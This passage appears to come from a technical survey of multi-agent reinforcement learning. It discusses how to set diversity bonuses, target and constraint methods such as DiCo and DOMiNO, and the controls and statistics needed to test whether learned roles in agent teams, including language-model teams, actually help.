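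## Setting the strength of the diversity term

Even a term that favours the right kind of diversity can lower the team's return if it counts for too much. Suppose training maximises return plus β times diversity, and only two joint policies are in contention. Policy A returns 10 with a diversity of 0.2, and policy B returns 9 with a diversity of 0.9. B comes out ahead when

9 + 0.9β > 10 + 0.2β,

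which means β > 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Below this weight, the bonus may change how quickly the team learns, but A is still the best policy. Above it, a perfect learner would choose B and give up a point of return. The designer cannot work out the threshold beforehand, because it depends on policies that training has yet to find.

### Why weights do not carry over

The threshold depends on the units of the task reward. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises A's return to 100, B's to 90, and the threshold to 14.3. Episode length also matters, because a bonus given at every step accumulates, while a reward for winning does not. Team size can matter too. R3DM sums its bonus over all agents, so the bonus tends to grow with the team, whereas CDS averages its bonus over agents.

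Published weights mostly come from trial and error. For CDS, Li and colleagues tried three values for each of three weights. They tuned the football settings on one drill and the StarCraft settings on two maps, then adjusted β again for the other maps. The final values of β range from 0.01 to 0.1 across six StarCraft maps. In football, β is 0.1, with a reward of 100 for winning and −1 otherwise. Dividing these rewards by 100 would require a β of 0.001 to keep the same balance.

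Exploration bonuses have the same problem. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a weight of 2.0 in particle environments, 1.0 in robot control and 0.01 in StarCraft-like battles, after trying two or three candidates for each setting on a single seed. In *Extending NGU to Multi-Agent RL* (2025), a weight of 0.1 worked best out of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Neither search gives much reason to expect the same weight to work in other environments.

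*Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023) recommends scaling the bonus so that neither reward dominates training. This is a sensible starting point, but the bonus can still change which policy ranks first. At the threshold weight of 1.43, the bonus makes up only an eighth of B's total score, yet any higher weight ranks B first.

### Reducing the weight during training

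One remedy is to start with a large weight and lower it to zero, as Jiang and Lu did with EOI in two tasks. If β starts at 2 and falls steadily to 0 over 10 million steps, policy B is best for the first 2.9 million steps and policy A is best after that.

Decay restores the original objective, but the team may not return to A, because the agents may have settled on B and stopped exploring by the time the weight is low. Decay makes most sense when the team needs diversity to discover a good policy but not to carry it out. The designer also has to choose how fast the weight falls.

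A bonus can instead fade as the policies become more different. Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO*, multiply a policy's diversity reward by

1 − (ℓ/ℓ₀)³,

where ℓ is its distance from the most similar other policy and ℓ₀ is the distance the designer wants. At half that distance, the policy still gets 87.5% of the reward. At ℓ₀ it gets nothing, and beyond ℓ₀ the reward pulls the policies back together.

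### Fixing the amount of diversity

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *Controlling Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, set a target for diversity and build it into the policies. In their method, DiCo, each agent's policy is the sum of a shared part and an individual deviation:

πᵢ(o) = π_shared(o) + (target / measured) × deviationᵢ(o).

DiCo measures diversity as System Neural Diversity (SND), the average pairwise distance between the agents' deviations from the shared action. Suppose the shared action is 0.1, two agents' deviations are +0.25 and −0.25, and the target SND is 0.3. The measured SND is 0.5, so DiCo multiplies both deviations by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The deviations become ±0.15, and the agents' actions become 0.25 and −0.05, which are 0.3 apart.

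This works because comparing two agents cancels the shared part, and scaling all the deviations by a factor scales every distance by the same factor. The proof covers deterministic actions and Gaussian policies. In practice, DiCo measures diversity on batches of training data and smooths the result over time, so the actual diversity can drift from the target early in training.

The target sets only the average diversity, so the agents can choose where to differ. In Navigation, two agents had to reach different goals, and each could see both goals. With a target of 0, they settled at the midpoint between the goals. Reward rose with the target, and the agents differed most when they were between the goals and had to move in opposite directions. At a target of 1.5, learning became unstable because the agents had to act differently even where both goals lay in the same direction. When both agents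 had the same goal, a target of 0 worked best.

The chasing game Tag provides the best evidence that the level of diversity matters. Two chasers without a constraint reached an SND of about 0.3, and both ran straight at the evader. Chasers with a DiCo target of 0.3 earned about the same reward, so the constraint alone did not help. With a target of 0.6, they earned almost twice as much and learned to block escape routes and trap the evader in a corner.

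In Dispersion, four agents trained with a diversity target of 6 went to four different pieces of food, while without the constraint, two agents sometimes still chased the same piece at the end of training. In Reverse Transport, where four agents push a box from inside, agents learned fastest with targets of 0 and 0.1, and a target of 1.2 did worse than no constraint. Each experiment used only three to five seeds, but the results fit what each task seems to require.

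A DiCo target does not depend on the scale of the task reward, but it does vary between tasks, from 0.1 in Reverse Transport to 6 in Dispersion. Bettini and colleagues suggest first training without a constraint, measuring the team's SND, and then trying targets near that value. A designer can also set a minimum or maximum SND and rescale the policies only when the team crosses it.

The range of possible actions limits how far apart agents' actions can be. If two agents have two-dimensional actions between −1 and 1 in each direction, the maximum distance is 2√2, or about 2.83. Finding this limit for larger teams means maximising distances, which is not a convex problem, although Bettini and colleagues describe it as one. The maximum always occurs with agents at corners of the action range, so for a small team a designer can find it by checking every combination of corners.

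When actions are bounded, agents can also appear more diverse than they are. If the largest possible action is 1, agents that aim for 2 and 5 both end up doing 1, although their measured distance is 3. Bettini and colleagues therefore penalise actions outside the range, which adds a term to the training objective even though DiCo was designed to avoid one.

### Changing roles when something happens

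DiCo gives each agent a permanent deviation network, so agents cannot simply swap jobs. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Büchi, Flageat and colleagues, 2026) instead assigns behaviours in response to events. An event is a change that affects what the team should do, such as a door opening, a teammate dropping out or a sensor detecting a goal.

When an event occurs, a central network takes all the agents' observations, the event and the diversity target as input. It gives each agent a low-rank adapter, a pair of small matrices whose product adjusts the last layer of the shared policy. Each agent keeps its adapter until the next event.

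To control diversity, Büchi and colleagues define Neural Manifold Diversity (NMD) as the average distance between two behaviours drawn at random from those the network produces. It uses the same distance between action distributions as SND but ignores which agent has which behaviour. If two agents swap jobs halfway through an episode, their policies averaged over the episode are identical, so SND is 0 while NMD is positive. SND measured at each moment would also be positive, so the difference matters only when a method treats each agent's policy as fixed for the whole episode.

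Training estimates NMD from many simulations at once and rescales the adapters' effects to match the target, as DiCo does with deviations. Because the simulations are pooled, NMD can be positive even when the drones always duplicate each other, for example if both fly to fire A in half the simulations and to fire B in the other half. The task reward has to discourage this duplication.

Büchi and colleagues' projection theorem shows that, under a fixed diversity target, the rescaling removes the part of the reward gradient that would change diversity. Suppose two drones' deviations are +0.25 and −0.25. An update that moves both deviations in the same direction changes the policies, but the rescaling cancels an update that moves them apart.

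For each deviation u, the theorem describes this with the matrix

P = I − u(∇NMD)ᵀ/NMD,

where I is the identity matrix and ∇NMD is the gradient of the measured diversity with respect to u. The theorem states that each P is a projection, meaning that applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. This is not true for one deviation at a time. For the first drone, P is 1 − 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, and applying it twice gives 0.25. The property does hold for the matrix that covers all the deviations together, so the general idea survives.

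The theorem also assumes that the policies have the same random noise, that the adapter acts linearly on the last layer, and that any function applied afterwards is close to linear. The method uses a tanh function to keep actions in range, which breaks the last assumption for large values. For example, outputs of 3 and 5 become actions of 0.995 and 0.9999, so a large measured difference almost disappears. With discrete actions, as in StarCraft, the rescaling is only approximate.

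Any positive diversity target rules out identical behaviour, even where identical behaviour is best. The theorem therefore does not establish Büchi and colleagues' conclusion that diversity can be controlled without interfering with maximising reward. In their tests, the method worked well with targets from about 0.1 to 10 in Navigation and Reverse Transport, but only from 0.5 to 1.8 in Dispersion and 0.2 to 1.0 in football.

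Over five seeds, the event-triggered method completed at least 95% of episodes in Navigation, Dispersion, Reverse Transport and a football game against a scripted team. In football, the four baselines (DiCo, HyperMARL, a plain shared policy, and CASH, which generates new policy weights at every step) completed almost no episodes.

Pressure Plate tests whether agents can change jobs in sequence. One of three agents must hold down a plate to open a door while the others go through. Another agent then holds down a plate on the far side so that the first can follow, and all three go to the goal. Only the event-triggered method solved this task. When it generated adapters only at the start, the last agent stayed behind the door.

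The ablations show how much each part contributed in the simpler tasks. The figures for each task are median completion rates over five seeds.

| Version | Navigation | Dispersion | Reverse Transport | Seeds that solved Reverse Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 96.0% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 5 of 5 |
| Adapters generated only at the start | 87.6% | 85.6% | 100.0% | 4 of 5 |
| SND instead of NMD | 84.9% | 89.6% | 99.6% | 3 of 5 |
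| No diversity control | 84.2% | 90.6% | 91.6% | 3 of 5 |

Both events and diversity control helped, mainly by making training more reliable. The comparison with other methods is less clear because DiCo and the plain shared policy lack two advantages: events that the designer defines in advance, and a central network, which needs every agent's observations during execution. Büchi and colleagues also searched for DiCo's best target only between 0.1 and 2.0, whereas Bettini and colleagues had used a target of 6 in Dispersion. The two versions of the task use different training algorithms, so the targets may not be comparable, but DiCo might have done better with a wider search.

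### Requiring a near-optimal return

A designer may find it easier to specify how much return the team can give up. DOMiNO trains a set of policies for the same task and makes them as different as possible, provided that each achieves at least a fraction α of the best return. With α = 0.9, the policies in the first example must return at least 9, so B qualifies and DOMiNO favors it. With α = 0.95, the minimum is 9.5 and only A qualifies.

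The first policy in the set maximises only the task reward, and its return is used as the estimate of the best possible return. Every other policy has an adjustable weight on the task reward, called a Lagrange multiplier, which rises when the policy's return is below the minimum and falls when it is above.

A return requirement can lead to compromises that no fixed weight would produce. Suppose policy C returns 9.5 with a diversity of 0.5. At a β of 1.43, A and B both score 10.29 and C scores 10.21, and at any other weight the gap between C and the best policy is larger. Under a return requirement of 9.5, C would be allowed and would rank above A. DOMiNO might still miss C in this example, because its changing weight could swing between A and B. Zahavy and colleagues do not prove that the method reaches the right solution, so the support for it is experimental.

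In one experiment with α = 0.9, a simulated walker trained with DOMiNO learned ten ways to stand, including on either leg and with its legs spread. Diversity changed smoothly as Zahavy and colleagues varied α. When they used fixed weights instead, the results jumped between high diversity with poor returns and low diversity with good returns. SMERL, a rival method, rewards diversity only when a policy already meets the return requirement, but it still needs a weight. The best weight for ten policies produced no diversity with other numbers of policies.

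Multiplying all rewards by 10 does not change which policies meet the requirement, but adding the same amount to every return can. If A and B return 110 and 109, B meets even a 95% requirement. *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic* (2024) notes that the rule also assumes positive returns. If the best return is −10, 90% of it is −9, which no policy can reach. A designer with negative returns should set the largest acceptable loss in return directly.

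Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, cite earlier work that found DOMiNO unstable in complex environments, and argue that α is hard for game testers to interpret. They look for weaknesses in the goalkeeper of an ice hockey game by training agents one after another. An agent gets no reward for a goal if an earlier agent scored with the same type of shot from within 2 metres of the same place. This method found six weaknesses that human testers had also found, while 20 ordinary training runs kept finding the same two kinds of shot. A tester can judge whether 2 metres is a sensible distance, which is harder to do with a distance between neural networks.

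In DOMiNO, each policy attempts the task alone. A designer could adapt the idea to a team by applying the requirement to the team's return, using a team trained only on the task reward as the reference. If the reference team performs poorly, the requirement will be too easy to meet. In the original two-drone problem, for example, a shared policy earns at most 0.5, so α = 0.9 would require a return of only 0.45.

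### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand et al., 2026) argues against adding a diversity bonus at all. With a bonus, a varied but worse policy can score higher than a better one, and an entropy bonus gives even bad actions some probability. The paper argues that an agent should instead vary its behaviour because it is unsure what the reward is.

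Their method, ROSA, replaces the single reward function with a distribution over possible ones. In its main version, it draws several actions independently from the same policy and counts only the best under each possible reward. Suppose there is only one fire, equally likely to be at A or B, and the policy picks A with probability p. With two draws, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − ½[p² + (1−p)²].

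Suppose a fire is equally likely to be at place A or place B, and two independent draws from a policy choose where to look. The chance that at least one draw picks the right place is 0.5 if the policy always picks the same place and 0.75 if it picks each half the time, so the best policy is varied even without a diversity bonus. If the fire is at A with probability 0.9, the best probability of picking A is 0.9 with two draws and about 0.63 with five, because with more draws, picking B more often adds less risk of missing A.

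The argument explains why a team might spread out to search, but it does not produce a division of labour. If two drones each toss a coin to choose between A and B, they find the fire 75% of the time, whereas sending one to each place always finds it. When the reward is known, ROSA needs only a single best action, but a team may still need specialists. GX-Chen and colleagues also tested single decisions and language models rather than teams. In one test, a language model learned mathematics from eight judges, some of them wrong, and ROSA was more robust to the errors than standard training.

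### What the designer must know beforehand

| Approach | What the designer must know | If all task rewards are 10 times larger | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus | How much return a unit of diversity is worth | The weight must also be 10 times larger | A worse policy becomes the best |
| Fixed target | How differently the agents should act, on average | The target stays the same | Agents must differ where they should act alike |
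| Return constraint | The best return and how much of it the team can give up | The required fraction stays the same | The team gives up return for useless differences |
| Uncertain reward | Which rewards are possible and how likely each is | The best policy stays the same | Agents vary their behaviour without coordinating |

Designers are most likely to know how much return they can give up, which favours the constraint, although it has the least direct evidence in teams. A fixed target is easier to justify when an earlier run has shown how differently the agents act. Designers who use a bonus should test each weight over several seeds and exclude the bonus when comparing returns, because a larger weight can raise a score that includes the bonus without improving the team.

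## Testing whether the learned roles matter

A team with learned roles can beat its baseline for reasons unrelated to the roles. It may have a larger network, better settings, more information or an intrinsic reward that improves exploration. Before crediting the roles, a designer has to give the baseline each of these advantages and check whether the team with roles still performs better.

### Controls and what they rule out

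| Test of the full method | What a clear result rules out |
|---|---|
| Compare with no roles and no information term | The team does just as well without either |
| Keep the roles but remove the information term | The roles help without the term |
| Replace learned roles with random ones | Any varied extra input is enough |
| Shuffle the learned roles among agents | The right mix of roles is enough, whoever holds them |
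| Compare with a role-free network of equal size | The gain comes from extra parameters |
| Give the baseline the same tuning budget | The gain comes from better settings |
| Swap roles during an episode | The policy ignores the role |
| Add unseen partners or change the team size | The agents rely on habits that fit only their training team |

Published role methods usually pass a few of these tests. For example, ROMA beat a QMIX network of about the same size, and CORD beat uniform random roles.

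The effect of random roles depends on how they are assigned. If each drone redraws its role by coin toss in every episode, the two drones duplicate each other half the time. But if the designer gives them different arbitrary labels before training and never changes them, the labels can solve the problem completely. A learned role that performs no better than these labels may still be useful, but learning it was unnecessary.

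Shuffling can mislead too. Suppose a trained pair always covers both fires because drone 1 has role A and drone 2 has role B.

| Change to the trained pair | Reward |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| The drones exchange roles | 1 |
| Each drone draws a role by coin toss | 0.5 on average |
| Both drones get role A | 0 |

The team depends entirely on its learned roles, but swapping them between agents does not lower its performance. A designer who ran only this test would wrongly conclude that the roles did not matter. Copying one agent's role to another reveals the dependence, because the team then performs worse.

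To test a role swap during an episode, the designer can save the simulator's state at some step and run the rest of the episode twice with the same random numbers, once with the original roles and once with the changed ones. Any difference in behaviour then comes from the roles. The return matters more than the agents' next actions, especially for R3DM, whose policy reward already encourages agents to have different action probabilities under different roles. A drop in return could mean that the new assignment is worse, or that training never included that combination of role and situation. Retraining a team with shuffled roles helps to distinguish these causes.

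Testing with unseen partners shows whether role assignment responds to teammates. Suppose a trained drone is paired with a partner that always flies to fire A. If the trained drone is still assigned role A half the time, the pair earns 0.5 on average. It averages 1 only if some part of the system detects the partner's habit and assigns the trained drone role B. The designer should set aside the test partners and team sizes before tuning anything.

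### How large a difference is large enough

Suppose a team with roles wins 70% of 200 test episodes and a team without them wins 68% of another 200. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 0.046.

The difference of 0.02 is less than half its standard error. An approximate 95% interval runs from −0.07 to +0.11, so the result does not show whether roles help. Shrinking the standard error to 0.01 would take about 4,300 episodes per team.

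Playing more episodes only measures these two trained teams more precisely, and another training run with the same method might produce a much better or worse team. If the true win rates of different runs have a standard deviation of 0.10, then with five runs per method, the difference in mean win rate has a standard error of at least 0.10 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.063, however many episodes each team plays. Measuring the variation between runs therefore requires training each method with several seeds, and each run, not each episode, counts as one observation of the method.

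*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) reports how the results of teams of small language models vary across test episodes and across training runs. In Cleanup, seven agents have to clean a river so that apples grow. One trained team averaged 93.3 apples per episode over 20 test episodes, with a 95% interval of about 86 to 101. Across five training runs, the standard deviation was 13.2 apples with that team's base model and 50.7 with another. The interval from a single run would badly mislead readers about how reliable the method is.

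### How well the older gains hold up

Most evidence for role methods comes from comparisons with QMIX or its relatives on the StarCraft benchmark SMAC. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) showed in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* how much those baselines depend on settings. They kept QMIX's central idea but changed its optimiser, return estimation, network width and exploration schedule, among other things.

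Ellis and colleagues found a different weakness in the benchmark. They trained policies that received only the agent's index and the time step, so each agent could learn only a fixed sequence of actions. The table shows both sets of results for some of the maps.

| Map | QMIX, ordinary settings | QMIX, tuned for the map | Policy that sees only index and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 100% | 100% | As good as a policy with full observations |
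| MMM2 | 98% | 100% | Does well |
| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | Wins often, but less than with full observations |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | Learns no good policy |
| corridor | 0% | 100% | Learns no good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | Learns no good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | Learns no good policy |

R3DM improved most clearly on its rivals on the last three maps. A fixed script cannot win these maps, so they test whether agents respond to the situation. But a tuned QMIX without any roles already wins at least 93% of the battles on them. On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the map used for R3DM's ablations, Hu, Harding and colleagues raised QMIX's win rate by 18% just by widening its layers from 64 to 256 units. The largest gain Goel and colleagues reported from R3DM was 20%.

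This does not prove that tuning explains the gains from roles. Hu, Harding and colleagues tested no role methods, they report the best win rate after searching on each map, and a role method might still reach the same level with less training. But equal tuning had already removed the reported advantage of some related methods. Several variants that relax QMIX's monotonicity constraint had each beaten QMIX in the papers that introduced them. When all the methods were tuned with the same kind of search, using one general group of settings for each method, QMIX averaged 94.9% on the hard tasks, QPLEX 92.5% and a weighted version of QMIX 90.5%. QPLEX, which CDS is built on, won 96% of its corridor battles with this tuning.

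The index-and-time result shows that agents can do well on MMM2 by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. ROMA and ACORM produced some of their most appealing pictures of roles changing during a battle on that map, but a win there is weak evidence that changing roles were necessary. Ellis and colleagues repeated the test on SMACv2, where unit types and starting positions vary, and the index-and-time policy learned nothing useful on any map. R3DM's modest gains on SMACv2 are therefore better evidence for its roles than its larger gains on SMAC. Ellis and colleagues also recommend testing on several benchmarks, since all the maps in one benchmark can share a flaw.

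### Where roles should help

If roles help because they divide labour, they should help a lot on tasks where agents need to differ and not at all on other tasks. *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL* (2022) offers a way to tell these tasks apart. Hu, Xie and colleagues averaged each agent's action probabilities over a stretch of the episode, computed the KL divergence in both directions between every pair of agents, and averaged over pairs. They measured this divergence on teams with separate networks, then compared the rewards of teams with separate, partly shared and fully shared networks, using eight seeds.

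The table uses the higher of their two diversity scores. Each reward is the gain since the point in training where the methods began to diverge. In the map names, "m" stands for marines. The last two teams mix unit types.

| Map | Role diversity | Separate | Partly shared | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4m_vs_3z | 12.1 | 12.1 | 12.5 | 12.3 |
| 2m | 12.2 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 17.6 |
| 4m_vs_4z | 19.3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
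| 1c1s1z_vs_1c1s3z | 22.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
| 1s1m1h1M_vs_5z | 22.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.1 |

Full sharing did relatively worse as diversity rose. Sharing did no harm on one of the two maps with four marines, but one extra enemy was enough to make it hurt performance on the other. This difference could not have been predicted from unit types alone.

The paper's theory explains the trade-off for the simple case where the team's value is a weighted sum of individual values. When n agents share a value function, they pool their data, so the sampling term in the error bound shrinks by a factor of roughly √n, which halves it for four agents. Sharing also adds a bias term to the bound, which depends on how far each agent's best value function is from the shared one and does not shrink with more data.

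The score is a rough guide. The map 4m_vs_4z ranks second from the bottom of these five on the lower of the two diversity scores, although sharing clearly hurt there. Separate networks can also differ for no useful reason, and the designer has to train them before measuring anything. Still, the study suggests a simple negative control, which is running the role method on a task where sharing works well. If the method gains as much there, its advantage probably comes from something other than a division of labour.

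### Why cluster plots are weak evidence

Papers on roles often include a plot in which the role vectors form separate groups. These plots commonly use t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane while trying to keep close neighbours together. t-SNE does not preserve distances between groups, so a wide gap in the plot need not mean a large difference between roles.

Training often guarantees that role vectors form separate clusters, as ACORM's clustering and contrastive loss do, but the policy may still ignore them. On the 3s5z_vs_3s6z map, ACORM's team attacked as one group even though its roles were well separated.

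Role names can make clusters look more meaningful than they are. ExRole, the role method for language-model teams, calls its roles Researcher, Analyst and Verifier. A fixed scoring rule picks these names from a list of four and avoids repeating a name where possible. The names would therefore suggest a division of labour even if the clusters differed only slightly.

Repeating the clustering with other random seeds is a useful minimum check. Liu, Han and colleagues did this three times for ExRole on the same data. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from 0.61 to 0.85. The roles were fairly stable, but they may still not be useful.

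### Learned roles in teams of language models

These controls are easy to run on language-model teams, where removing or shuffling a role can be as simple as editing a prompt. Most of these systems do not optimise the information between role and behaviour, so running the controls on them tests whether roles are useful, not whether an information term is a good way to learn them.

Liu, Han and colleagues compared ExRole with no roles and with hand-written, random and shuffled roles, using 200 questions from each of three benchmarks. Each cell gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, then the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. One version of ExRole uses the same trainable weights for all roles, and the other uses a router to adjust those weights for each role.

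| Team | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExRole, shared weights | 31.5 / 43.2 | 49.0 / 59.1 | 30.0 / 38.3 |
| ExRole, routed weights | 30.0 / 41.5 | 50.0 / 59.7 | 30.5 / 37.8 |
| One agent | 16.5 / 28.8 | 36.5 / 43.6 | 27.0 / 36.0 |
| Three agents, no roles | 20.0 / 31.6 | 38.0 / 44.5 | 33.5 / 44.4 |
| Hand-written roles | 13.0 / 23.4 | 31.5 / 37.8 | 33.0 / 42.9 |
| Random roles | 16.5 / 28.0 | 36.0 / 43.1 | 34.5 / 43.9 |
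| Shuffled learned roles | 8.5 / 19.1 | 42.3 / 50.0 | 33.5 / 42.4 |

ExRole beat every control in the table on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, but every three-agent control beat it on HotpotQA, where search is harder because the agents look through all of Wikipedia instead of a prepared collection. The HotpotQA gap in exact answers between ExRole and random roles is about one standard error, which is too small to show that learned roles do harm, but the large gains on the other two datasets did not carry over.

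A smaller experiment undermines the MuSiQue result too. Liu, Han and colleagues trained four teams for the same number of updates, with and without learned roles, and with and without extra credit for useful individual turns. The exact scores were:

| | With turn credit | Without turn credit |
|---|---|---|
| Learned roles | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| No learned roles | 26.5% | 29.0% |

A team without learned roles got 20.0% in the main comparison but 26.5% or 29.0% here. Most of ExRole's advantage on MuSiQue therefore seems to come from training rather than from its roles. The remaining advantage is 3.5 points with turn credit and 0.5 points without it. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of each difference is about 4.5 points, and each team had only one training run.

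The router comes closest to a diversity term, because its training includes a small penalty when different roles use similar weights. The router changed the exact score by −1.5 points on MuSiQue and +1.0 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and both 95% intervals include zero.

ExRole's roles affect what agents do, and they help predict an agent's next action even when its identity is known. Liu, Han and colleagues swapped roles between agents, testing nine combinations of speaking order and role assignment for each version. In the shared version, the Jensen–Shannon distance (a symmetric measure of how much two distributions differ) was 0.268 between the actions of different roles and 0.004 between those of different agents with the same role.

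The team's exact score averaged 29.2% over the nine combinations, close to the usual 31.5%. It hardly mattered which agent held which role, which makes sense because all three run the same model. The 8.5% for shuffled roles must then reflect more than who held each role, perhaps a difference in training. The order in which the roles acted did matter, and the team did best when the Verifier went first and the Analyst last. The roles were swapped between episodes, so these results don't show whether a team benefits from changing roles partway through an episode.

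### Specialists without better answers

Roles can change behaviour without improving the result, so behaviour and results need separate measurements. Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Beyond Division of Labor*. In each team, the same model plays a Planner, an Executor and a Reviewer, and the team has up to six rounds to solve a mathematics or science problem. In the role-free version, all three agents get the same general prompt.

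To measure specialisation, Yang and colleagues counted how often all three agents gave their own final answer in the first round. For each of three models, this happened on at most 12% of mathematics problems with roles and at least 85% without them. The role-free prompt asks every agent for an answer, which accounts for part of the difference. The role instructions created a division of labour, but they did not improve the team's first submitted answer. Accuracy was the same with and without roles for gemma-4, about the same for Llama-3.3, and 5 points higher without roles for gpt-oss.

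Roles made teams worse at recovering from a wrong first answer. An evaluator that knew the solution told the team it was wrong and gave a hint. With gemma-4, role-free teams then recovered in 61% of cases and teams with roles in 22%. The Reviewer had to approve each submission and often refused, so teams with roles submitted 1.27 answers per initially failed problem, compared with 3.20 for role-free teams. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round regardless of the Reviewer's approval, recovery rose from 20% to 61% on a set of 400 problems. The drop in recovery came mostly from the Reviewer's power to block submissions, not from dividing the work. These comparisons were exploratory, and the forced-submission test covered one model in one run.

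Removing roles as a control can also remove information that agents need. In one version of their experiment, deleting the role prompts also deleted the place where agents received the evaluator's feedback. The team without roles then recovered only 5% of the time, which made roles look very helpful. The same mistake is easy to make with neural networks. For example, CORD's roles carry information from the whole team's observations, so a baseline without roles should receive those observations some other way.

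A role label alone may do even less than full role instructions. In Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, a single agent wrote machine-learning programs for five datasets. Calling it a data scientist, researcher, analyst or engineer barely changed its scores. Step-by-step expert instructions without any role label raised the F1 score on one dataset from 65.3 to 94.6. Each configuration ran only once, but an improvement that large suggests role prompts help when they contain a useful procedure. A fair random-role control should therefore contain as much practical guidance as the learned role.

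### High scores without coordination

A trained team can score well even if its members hardly work together. In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, two cooks work in separate halves, and each can make and deliver soup alone. Mao and Perrault gave each cook its own small set of trainable weights on top of a shared language model. The pair delivered 6.8 soups per episode, compared with 2.25 when both cooks shared one set, which looks like a large benefit from specialisation.

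The cooks never passed each other an item, and one of them chose to wait 72% of the time. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler. When they ran each cook alone, one delivered four soups and the other delivered two, a total that nearly matches the team's score. The second cook may therefore have contributed a little, but the two worked independently.

An identity reward would not detect this, because a busy cook and an idle one are easy to tell apart, and their behaviour could carry the full 0.693 nats of information about which agent is which. Running each agent alone does detect it, and so does replacing one agent with an idle one and measuring how much the team's performance drops.

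A second kitchen served as the control. One cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window, so neither can finish a soup alone. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode, and each cook delivered none on its own. The team scored similarly in the first kitchen but did not need both cooks there.
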